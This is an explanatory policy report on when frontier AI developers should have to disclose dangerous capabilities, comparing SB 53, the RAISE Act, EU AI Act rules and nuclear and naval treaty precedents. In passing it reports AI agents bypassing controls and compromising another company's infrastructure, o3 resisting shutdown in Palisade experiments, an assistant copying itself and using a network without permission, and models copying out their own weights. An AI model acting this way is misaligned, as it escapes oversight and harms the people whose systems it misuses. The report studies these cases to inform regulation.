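# When the duty to disclose frontier AI capabilities should start

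## What a disclosure trigger is, and how to judge one

A disclosure trigger is the event that starts a duty to report. For frontier AI models (general-purpose models near the limit of current capability), the trigger determines how long a company can know that its model is dangerous before a regulator or the public finds out. Different laws use different events, and some use several.

The choice matters because developers use their models internally well before they sell them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to writing reports on such use, puts this period at weeks or months. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a well-documented case. In the model's system card (the technical report that a developer publishes about a model), Anthropic describes early signs during training that the model would be very capable. Worried about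 damage to its own infrastructure, the company for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February 2026. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release, offered the model to a few partners for cyber defence, and published the system card on 7 April.

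The public account therefore came six weeks after first internal use, and longer after the first signs in training, which Anthropic does not date. Government organisations were among the testers and knew sooner, but Anthropic gives no date for their testing, so a reader of the card cannot tell whether officials had two days' notice or a month's. A rule with a fixed trigger would have set in advance when officials had to be told.

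### The parts of a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty has six parts: who must report, what they must report on, what triggers the report, how soon after the trigger it is due, who receives it, and what it must contain. The incident rule in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has all six. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public database of AI laws, requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Because the trigger is discovery, if nobody at the company notices an incident for three months, the report can lawfully arrive three and a half months after the incident.

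A short deadline does not guarantee an early report if the clock starts late. Suppose odd entries appear in a company's logs on day 1, enough for a reasonable engineer to believe that a model has escaped its limits, and the company confirms it on day 21. A rule allowing 72 hours from confirmation requires a report by day 24. A rule allowing 15 days from reasonable belief requires one by day 16.

When to disclose also depends on who receives the disclosure, because a confidential note to a regulator can go out when a public report would help attackers. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, argues in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers need not announce a capability on the day they find it, just as people who responsibly disclose software flaws do not.

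Timing is easy to leave out when designing a disclosure duty. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) covers the goals, content, recipients and institutions of reporting, but none of its main sections is about when to report. Content has gaps too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on models that companies use only internally.

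### The main laws and orders

Three US states, the European Union and two US presidents have written rules on what frontier developers report. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both use California's compute threshold, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All three states put extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened its registration portal for large developers. The Illinois law takes effect in two stages, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the second, which includes outside audits, to January 2028.

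Federal policy has moved from mandatory reporting to voluntary access. President Biden's executive order 14110 of 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the government, and the next administration revoked it on its first day in office, as Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* describes. Its successor in this area, order 14409, expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

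| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Coverage | Date of effect, as of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act (general-purpose model rules) and Code of Practice | European Union | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties where a model poses systemic risk; the Code covers its signatories | Duties since 2 August 2025; Code out since 10 July 2025 |
| SB 53 | California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 |
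| RAISE Act | New York | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Order 14110 | United States (federal) | Developers of powerful dual-use models; owners of large computing clusters | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Order 14409 | United States (federal) | Developers that volunteer, for models with advanced cyber capabilities | 2 June 2026 |

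Being covered by a disclosure law is separate from triggering a duty to disclose. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer, and so comes under the law, when it starts a training run in which it intends to pass the compute threshold. This is perhaps months before it has anything to report about that model.

### A model's life, and what a regulator can still do

The value of a report depends on what its reader can still change. The stages below overlap, and a model can go through some of them more than once. This is one reason there is no single moment when a model comes into existence.

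At the planning stage, the developer decides how large the model will be, gathers data and reserves computing power. A regulator who learns of the plan at this point still has all its options. It can ask for strong security before there are any weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to steal, agree a schedule of tests, or argue for a smaller training run. But the developer can only give it a forecast of the model's capabilities, because the model doesn't exist yet. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) lists such forecasts among the things that governments might one day require.

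While the main training run is producing the weights, a regulator can still ask the developer to stop, or to improve security first. Once the run ends, the option of stopping it is gone for good, or nearly so. METR points out that a company can end the risks of public access by taking a model offline, and the risks of internal use by halting that use, but halting training does nothing to prevent theft. The weights already exist and could be stolen for as long as the company keeps them.

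During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots). A checkpoint already works as a model, so the developer can test it while training continues. This puts a regulator in an unusually good position, because there is real evidence while most options are still open. But it can be hard to tell which version a result describes. Anthropic had several snapshots of Mythos Preview, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and most results in its system card are for the final snapshot. A report on "the model" therefore needs to state which version was tested.

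Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behaviour and can add capability. Test results from an earlier checkpoint may no longer hold afterwards, so it is useful for a regulator to request a second round of tests.

Testing happens alongside all this, but it should be considered separately because it gives the developer its first solid evidence of danger. A regulator with that evidence can repeat the tests, warn the people who would have to defend against the model, and ask for safeguards before anyone relies on the model. Some of the earliest evidence never appears in a test report. *AI Emergency Preparedness* proposes that officials interview employees, because researchers are often among the first to notice a new capability.

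The next stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The risks can be higher at this stage than with the product later released to customers, because staff may run versions with fewer safeguards and may let the model read and write company code or start training runs. Once internal deployment has begun, a regulator can still press for narrower permissions and closer monitoring, but it can't undo work the model has already done, and some of that work may be part of the next model. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment for this reason.

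With limited access, selected outside organisations get the model before the public does, or the public never gets it. A regulator can help choose these organisations, and operators of critical systems can use the time to fix their software. Order 14409 places its voluntary window just before this stage, letting the government get a covered model up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners. The developer can still withdraw any partner's access if something goes wrong.

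An announcement doesn't change who has access to a model, but it lets people prepare. METR gives the example of image generation. People who know that a model can make photorealistic pictures of anything can be suspicious of pictures, which makes them harder to fool. A company can announce a model without releasing it to the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A regulator that first learns of a model from its announcement has lost the chance to ask questions before everyone else does.

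General release makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a regulator can still seek better filters or a withdrawal, though neither undoes harm done before then. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy.

A developer may modify a model after releasing it, or without ever releasing it, by training it further, adding tools or loosening its filters. A regulator that learns of the change can ask for a new risk assessment. For a product on sale, a new version usually reveals the change. Internal systems have no release cycle, as Kwon and Casper observe, so a company can alter them continuously with no visible event to mark each change.

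### Event triggers, knowledge triggers and periodic reports

Some of these stages begin with an act, such as starting a run or giving a partner access. A rule has an event trigger if the duty starts with an act or occurrence, and a knowledge trigger if the duty starts when someone learns a fact or has reason to believe it. A periodic report is due on fixed dates whether or not anything has happened. SB 53 uses all three: a developer publishes a transparency report when it deploys a model, reports an incident after discovering it, and sends the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

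Event triggers don't depend on how dangerous a model is. If the trigger is release, a company must file the same report whether the model is harmless or dangerous, and it doesn't have to report a dangerous model that it keeps internal. The advantage is that nobody has to work out what the company knew.

Knowledge triggers target the danger directly, but the rule must state which fact the company has to know. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Executive Order 14110, even while in effect, never required companies to run specific tests or to report the emergence of particular capabilities. Knowledge triggers also depend on whose judgement counts. Under a US securities rule, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, so the four days don't start until the company itself makes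 that decision.

Periodic reports avoid both problems and miss whatever falls between two dates. When Mythos Preview went into internal use, Anthropic's most recent voluntary Risk Report discussed nothing more capable than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the gap. If reports fall due every 91 days and a model spends 42 days in internal use before the public hears of it, as Mythos Preview did, the chance that a due date lands inside those 42 days is 42/91, or about 46%. (This treats the start of internal use as random relative to the reporting calendar. A developer that chose its dates could do worse than that.)

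The law treats capability findings and incidents differently. A capability finding is evidence inside the company that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has been harmed, such as the zero-day results for Mythos Preview. An incident is something a model has done, such as causing harm, escaping its limits or acting without authorisation. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. That is an incident in the ordinary sense, but each law has its own definition, and three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require injury or other harm.

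US law covers capability findings much less than incidents. A Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 found no broad legal requirement to disclose alarming new capabilities or deceptive behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. There is a decent case for giving findings more emphasis than incidents, since a finding leaves time to act and an incident may not. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues, for a government-led project, that developers should have to report a capability at a lower level than the one at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The same reasoning seems to apply to private companies. If the two levels were the same, the regulator would learn of the danger only once the risk was already unacceptable.

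### Five tests for a trigger

Five questions help in comparing triggers:

- How early does it come?
- How informative can the report be by then?
- Can an outsider check the date?
- How easily can a developer avoid it?
- What does it cost?

California's legislature adopted some of these criteria for a related problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year how the law defines a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether people can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. The statute doesn't list avoidance or the informativeness of reports, which makes sense for a definition of coverage but would be a serious omission for a trigger.

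How early a disclosure comes is best judged by what the regulator can still do when it arrives. Two weeks' notice, with test results, before outside partners get a model with strong cyber skills may be more useful than three months' notice of a training plan that gives only a number of chips. Policymakers face the same conflict between acting early and having good evidence when they write the rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence sooner, so that later laws can be based on it.

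Whether an outsider can check the date depends on what traces the event leaves. A public release leaves many, because users, researchers and journalists notice it. A computing cluster is physical and has a location, and Executive Order 14110 required owners to report the existence and location of large ones. First internal use leaves almost no traces. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, since regulators need information to oversee internal systems, and only oversight could compel companies to provide it. A date that outsiders can't check is still of some use, because a false statement can carry a penalty and employees can speak up, but the rule then depends heavily on companies' honesty.

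Developers can avoid a trigger by staying just under a numerical threshold, by calling an activity something else, or by not running tests. Under the state laws, giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. This exemption is sensible because it avoids discouraging outside testing, but it also gives a company a reason to describe early commercial access as evaluation. A persistent weakness of knowledge triggers is that a company can avoid making capability findings by not testing for dangerous capabilities.

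Staff time is probably the smallest drawback of a disclosure duty. A report can leak trade secrets or point thieves towards a valuable target, and METR, which favours more transparency, concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection. To limit this risk, the state laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. Disclosure also makes work for the regulator. If developers report every odd test result, officials have to pick out the few that matter, and *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the choices California has to get right early. The effect on testing is the hardest to estimate. A developer that must report every bad result may run fewer tests, which would reduce the evidence the trigger is meant to collect.

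## Why a copyable model has no single moment of coming into being

Regulators in older fields often start the clock at a moment of embodiment, the datable physical event at which a regulated object comes into being, such as the laying of a ship's keel or the building of a reactor or chemical plant. The argument that a frontier model has no such moment goes like this:

1. A duty to report needs an event with a date.
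2. Older regimes take that date from a physical change in one object.
3. A model is information, and it exists as many checkpoints, copies and variants.
4. The same weights can gain a dangerous ability later, through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), new tools or more computation at run time.
5. So no one physical event marks the arrival of the ability.

The argument that a copyable model has no single moment of coming into being is mostly right, but it proves less than it seems to. A model's history includes many physical events that can be dated. It is hard to find one that happens only once, that outsiders can observe, and that comes before the danger.

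### Dates that don't depend on a physical object

A duty to report needs a date, but that date doesn't have to mark a physical change. Quarterly reports, for example, follow the calendar. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, a developer should estimate, before starting its main training run, how much computation it will use. If the estimate passes a threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification period can therefore start with a forecast, before any weights exist.

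A law can also create the date it needs through registration. US states give companies registration numbers, and a company remains the same legal entity even after all its staff and property have changed. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a similar device for AI agents, called an algorithmic corporation. It would have a human owner, a unique identifier and a secure digital certificate, which AI systems would need to act on its behalf. The proposal is meant to settle who is liable for what AI agents do, but it could also be used for disclosure. A developer could register a model and file every later report under that registration. The registration date would be clear, but the developer would choose it unless the law tied registration to some other event, and lawmakers would still have to decide which event to use.

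Some older regimes already regulate information, so the premise about them is also too strong. Under US export controls, an engineer who emails controlled technical drawings to an overseas facility makes an export on the date of the email. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, these rules were "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A public chatbot instead produces new text on demand, in unlimited amounts, for users who may be anonymous. An expert can need hours to work out whether a single document falls under the rules, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can hide.

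The same article describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked plain questions of public models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that the arms export rules would probably control, in at least one category of defence equipment. Nobody built the equipment to check that the information was correct. If the result holds, products already on sale had an ability that export officials care about, and no event had marked when they gained it.

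Weights are closer to the engineer's drawings than a chatbot's answers are, because they are a file, and sending a file is a single transfer with a date. But the recipient of a set of weights can later get capabilities out of them that nobody could on the day of the transfer, which isn't true of a drawing of a radar part.

### Exact copies and near-copies

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story in which a user lets an AI assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors are involved and find no easy answer. The copies might count as one agent or as many. Counting hardware doesn't help, because one conversation can move between chips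 in data centres on several continents. An agent can also change piece by piece, first its weights, then its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then its memory, until nothing of the original is left.

These difficulties are real for liability law, but a disclosure regulator has an easier job. Arbel and colleagues want to find groups of AI systems that pursue the same goals, so that penalties fall on the right group and deter it. The regulator mainly wants to know what a set of weights can do and who controls it. It can easily recognize perfect copies of the weights by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file that is the same for every perfect copy and different for practically anything else.

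Near-copies are harder to classify than exact copies. One more step of training changes the fingerprint, and so does quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Yet the model may behave almost exactly as before. If a law treated every new fingerprint as a new model, a developer would have thousands of models by the end of one training run. Someone has to decide which differences make a new model, because comparing the files doesn't settle it.

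### How the same weights become more dangerous

The premise that the same weights can gain abilities later conflates two kinds of change. Fine-tuning produces a new file, so the change has a date and the developer can test the result. Tools and extra run-time computation leave the file unchanged, so only they can make the same weights dangerous later.

Systems built on the same weights can have different capabilities because they have access to different tools. A public chatbot can write code but can't run it on the developer's servers, while an internal system may be able to.

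A user can increase run-time computation by letting the model work longer or make more attempts. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 2% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the user can easily check whether an exploit works. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. A developer that tested with 10 attempts could honestly report that the model usually fails, even though it would usually succeed for a customer who could pay for 100.

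Even a few words can change what a model does. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research on whether AI models resist being shut down. When the researchers changed the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", OpenAI's o3 model resisted less, although its weights were the same. The new wording changed the model's behaviour but probably not its ability, and o3 is now an old model.

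Supporters of a single moment could argue that the ability existed when training ended and later events only revealed it. This seems right when the ability appears after repeated attempts or rewording, but it is less convincing when the ability depends on a tool that didn't exist when training ended, or on fine-tuning with data that wasn't in the original training set. The argument also doesn't help much with deciding when to disclose, because a company can't report an ability at the end of training if it only discovers it a year later.

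### Storage, data centres and theft

Model weights may be information, but they are always stored on physical hardware, and the computer records when it writes each checkpoint file. This is a fair objection to the claim that nothing physical happens when a model comes into being. The recorded time still doesn't work as a trigger for disclosure, because the company saves many checkpoints during a training run, keeps the records itself, and learns nothing about a checkpoint's abilities by saving it.

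Data centres are much easier to see, and a large training run needs one. What an observer can infer from the building is limited. The European Commission gives a formula for estimating training computation from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the share of that speed achieved in practice. Someone watching the site might make a decent guess at N and H. But L and U depend on what the company is doing inside, and the same chips could spend a month training one large model or answering customers' questions. Even from the developer, the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A data centre gives a useful date for a company's capacity to train something, but not for any particular model.

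Copying can also have a date. When a company sends weights to a partner, both can log the transfer, and if a thief takes them, good security logs may show when. Copying changes who controls the ability, which can matter more to the public than when the ability first appeared.

California and the EU treat the theft of a model's weights differently. The text of SB 53 in AGORA counts it as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves took the weights in March and first used them to injure someone in September, California's 15-day reporting period couldn't start before September under that part of the definition. The Commission's guidelines are stricter, because they apply the AI Act's incident-reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches. These include theft of the weights, even if no one is hurt, and cases in which a model copies its own weights out.

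The table compares the main physical events in a model's life.

| Event | How often it happens | Visible from outside? | What a regulator could learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The main training run starts | Usually once | Not reliably | A large model is on the way |
| The developer saves a checkpoint | Many times | No | Nothing about ability until someone tests it |
| Staff start using a version for real work | Once per version | No | The model now has influence inside the company |
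| The developer grants a new tool or permission | Many times | Rarely | The same weights can now do more |
| The weights go to another company | Once per recipient | Sometimes | Someone else now controls a copy |
| A thief copies the weights | Unpredictable | Rarely | Someone unknown controls a copy |
| The developer publishes the weights | Once per version | Yes | Nobody can withdraw the model |

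So a copyable model has no single moment of coming into being, but it does have several events that lawmakers can use as triggers for disclosure. They also need a rule for which versions to treat as one model. Without that rule, nobody can tell whether last year's report still covers this year's model.

### How the EU defines one model

The European Commission admits that it is hard to say where one model stops and the next begins, citing quantisation, the merging of weights from several models, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It therefore defines a model very broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before this don't count as the start. Everything the developer later does to the model, or has someone else do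 on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, including changes after the model goes on sale.

This avoids treating each checkpoint as a new product, and it means that a developer notifies the Commission once and then relies on its own continuing checks. For a model with systemic risk (broadly, one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models), the developer has to keep assessing risk throughout the lifecycle, more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Kwon and Casper find a weakness in this, because EU rules call for reassessment when a model's capabilities change materially but leave the developer to decide which changes are material.

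A different rule applies when another company changes the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indicator of such a difference if it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this test never applies to the original developer. Doubling a model's training would therefore produce a new model only if an outside company did it.

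If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations where the original has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 where it doesn't. Oddly, this means a company can have to take on a provider's duties sooner because the original developer didn't disclose the figure. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 for a modifier that knows this, but about 3.3 × 10^24, a sixth of that, for one that doesn't.

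The threshold is a fraction because training a bigger model on the same extra data takes more computation, so a fixed number would penalise anyone who modifies a large model. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold currently and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It also concedes that training computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

The test has another gap because the guidelines don't tell modifiers how to add up successive changes. If five companies modify a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original training computation, together they double the total, but none reaches the one-third threshold. This is a version of the Ship of Theseus puzzle in which a different carpenter replaces each plank.

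According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that makes a large modification to a model has to document only the change and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines are stricter. Under them, that limit covers technical documentation, copyright policy and the summary of training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. A company that read only the FAQ could miss these duties, which are the most important.

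The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes.

### "Substantially modified" in California

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified" or set a computation test for when a changed model needs a new report. It requires a large developer's published safety framework to describe how the company determines when it has modified a model enough to require one.

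Large developers therefore write their own trigger, but SB 53 limits their discretion. It requires a developer to follow its framework and forbids materially false statements about whether it does. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so loosening its test just before releasing an awkward model would leave a public record.

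Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a report, though a shorter one, when they deploy a substantially modified model. But only large developers have to write a framework, so a smaller one has neither a statutory definition of "substantially modified" nor a published test of its own.

Industry uses the phrase too. Anthropic has proposed a transparency framework under which developers would update their disclosures if they substantially modify a model. There is good reason to leave the term open, since any fixed test would become outdated. But without a fixed test, two companies could make the same change and only one of them would report it.

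A bigger limit is that the duty depends on deployment. If a developer transforms a model and keeps it internal, it doesn't have to publish a new transparency report, and the change appears only in the periodic summaries of internal risk, if at all. Kwon and Casper find that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines which changes require updated disclosure between those summaries.

### Hard cases

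A developer may save a checkpoint and never run it. With a save every four hours, a 90-day training run produces 540 checkpoints, and a report on each would overwhelm the regulator with information about files nobody has tested. In the EU, if the training run is large enough, the developer should already have notified the regulator of the model the checkpoint belongs to, and must keep that model secure throughout its lifecycle. SB 53 requires no report because the developer hasn't deployed anything, though a large developer must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights. Requiring no separate report for the checkpoint seems reasonable, as long as the developer keeps a dated list of checkpoints and their fingerprints. A further report makes sense if someone later puts the checkpoint to real work or if it leaves the company.

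A model's developer should make one report on what the model can do, no matter how many copies are running. But copies can differ. Arbel and colleagues observe that someone can copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Copies can also work together, and Kwon and Casper warn that groups of cooperating systems may behave in ways that no single system does. Neither the EU's definition of a lifecycle nor SB 53's definition of a frontier model depends on the number of copies. There is a good case for a second report when a developer first lets large numbers of copies coordinate, because tests of one copy are then weak evidence about the group.

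A five-hour fine-tune on a thousand chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, takes 7.2 × 10^21 operations. If the original model took 10^26, the EU's one-third threshold is about 4,600 times higher, so another company that did this fine-tune would have no duties as a provider under the computation test. If the original developer did it, the EU would treat the result as the same model, and the developer would have to update its documents and consider whether the risk had changed. In California, the developer would publish a new report only if it deployed the result and judged the change substantial. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case who the modifier is, and control over the weights is an important factor.

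Computation is a poor guide here. A five-hour fine-tune that removes a model's refusals could matter far more for safety than a month of training that teaches it Icelandic. A better rule would require the developer to report again when it removes safeguards from a version that people will use, or when a new test shows a clear jump in a dangerous ability. The Commission has kept some discretion over modifications by outside companies, because the one-third test is only an indicator of whether the model has changed significantly.

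Giving an old model new tools involves no training, so a computation test can't detect it. It is also unclear whether a model with unchanged weights could be a "substantially modified version" under SB 53. EU rules for AI systems, meaning products built around models, handle this better. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, gives the example of a system that moves into a higher risk category because someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. The duties change even if the software stays the same. For frontier models, the natural equivalent is the moment when a developer grants a powerful permission, such as letting the model alter production code or launch training runs. A company has to switch such permissions on, so it can record the date. The company that grants the permission should report, even if another company trained the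 model.

Distillation is a harder case. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, then 1 × 10^24 to generate private outputs from it and 2 × 10^24 to train a small model on those outputs. Under the European Commission's counting rules, the small model's total is 3 × 10^24, well below the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The total includes the compute used to generate the outputs, even those the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the large model. If the outputs were publicly accessible, the compute used to generate them wouldn't count either. A small model could therefore gain much of a large model's skill without reaching the threshold.

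In the EU, it isn't clear whether a small model distilled from a larger one counts as a new model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, and it treats everything a developer does after the large training run as part of one lifecycle. Yet its rules for counting training compute distinguish the "parent" from the model trained on its outputs. If the two share a lifecycle, the developer must include the small model in its continuing risk assessment; otherwise, the systemic-risk duties may not apply to the small model at all. A company that distils a competitor's model through a paid service is almost certainly making a new model, and the competitor may never find out. California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention data generated by another model. In the same statute, the legislature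 acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

The last case is open weights that another company modifies. Say the original took 2 × 10^26 operations and the second company adds 10^25, or 5%. That is below the EU's one-third line. In California, the modified model is probably a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and this company has used a tenth of it. On the most natural reading it owes no report. (The definition refers back to a total that includes the original run, so a court could disagree.)

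The duty fits the original developer better, but only up to a point, because that developer may not know that the second company exists. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, it has to consider cheap modifications before it publishes the weights, while it can still decide against publishing, and its report should cover what other people could easily turn the model into.

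## How arms control and nuclear safeguards fix a starting date

Treaties on warships, nuclear plants, chemical weapons and missiles cover physical objects, so their negotiators could choose which moment in an object's life should start a duty to report. That moment can be the decision to build the object, the start of construction, or first operation. For an AI model, the rough equivalents are the company's decision to train it, the main training run, and the first time staff use it for real work.

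A rule can also require notice a fixed time before an event, such as 180 days before a plant starts operating. The deadline still depends on the date of first operation, but the rule also creates a waiting period, because a government that wants to start the plant next month must give notice and wait. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first made widely available to staff on 24 February 2026, a 180-day rule would have required notice by 28 August 2025. The company may not have known by then that it would have a model worth reporting. Models develop faster than reactors, so they would need a much shorter notice period.

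### Keels and finished ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. A country that replaced a battleship or aircraft carrier had to tell the others "promptly" when its government authorised the new ship, when it laid the keel (the bottom beam of the hull, where building starts) and when it completed the ship. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) also required the ship's displacement and dimensions, both as planned and as built. Reporting at both stages would suit AI models well, since a developer can forecast a model's abilities before training and measure them afterwards. The treaty set no deadline in days, though, so it would have been hard to prove that a report was late.

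The same dates determined when a country had to scrap its old ship. It had to start disabling the old ship by the day it completed the replacement. If the replacement was delayed, it had to start within four years of laying the new keel, so it couldn't keep both ships by leaving the new one unfinished. A rule for AI could do the same by making a report due at first internal use or a fixed number of months after training starts, whichever comes first, so that a company couldn't put off the report indefinitely by calling its model unfinished.

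The notice rule didn't provide for inspectors, but a battleship of up to 35,000 tons took many months to build on a slipway, so a foreign naval attaché could roughly check when its keel was laid, if not its exact tonnage. Keel-laying was also visible enough to support a ban. In the 1930 successor treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (reproduced by NavWeaps), the parties agreed not to lay keels for replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Like laying a keel, starting a training run comes before the danger, but an observer sees only a data centre that was already busy.

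For warships built for countries outside the treaty, the builder's government had to report the date the contract was signed as well as the date the keel was laid. A contract date is harder to fake than the date of an internal decision because the buyer also has a copy of the contract. AI companies sign similar contracts for chips, electricity and cloud computing. Governments later moved the starting point even earlier, and a 1936 naval treaty (National Library of New Zealand) refers to annual programmes of construction.

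A ship's keel date doesn't reflect later changes to the ship, so the 1922 treaty restricted those changes separately. Countries could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to an existing ship but, with a few exceptions, couldn't change its side armour or main guns. California's undefined phrase "substantially modified" is much vaguer than these limits, partly because nobody has found a measure of a model's abilities as dependable as tonnage is for ships.

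### The two versions of Code 3.1

Nuclear safeguards offer the closest precedent for disputes about when to report an AI model, because the regulator tried one starting date, found it too late and moved it earlier. Under a safeguards agreement, a state lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that it isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Iran's agreement requires it to provide design information on a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed document, sets the specific deadline.

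The original Code 3.1, from 1976, normally required states to submit design information at least 180 days before a facility was due to receive its first nuclear material. Acton writes in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009) that this left the IAEA too little time to plan its inspections. The agency's board changed the rule in 1992. Under the modified version, preliminary design information is due as soon as a state decides to construct a facility or to authorise construction, "whichever is earlier" (IAEA, *Statement by the Legal Adviser*, 2009). The state must then send more detail as the design develops.

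Besides giving inspectors more time, the modified code made it a violation to build a nuclear facility without declaring it, so discovering an undeclared building site is evidence that a state is hiding something. Under the original code, a state could lawfully leave a half-built enrichment plant (a plant that concentrates uranium for reactor fuel or bombs) unreported for years. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) adds that, without early design information, the agency has less confidence that no other facilities are under construction. A duty that began with the decision to train a model would have a similar effect, since an unreported training run would be a violation from its first day.

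### The dispute over Fordow

Iran accepted the modified code by letter in February 2003. On 29 March 2007 it told the IAEA that it had suspended the modified code, which its parliament hadn't ratified, and would return to the 1976 version. The IAEA asked it to reconsider. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), the agency argued that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement one side can't change the arrangements alone, and that the agreement has no mechanism for suspending them.

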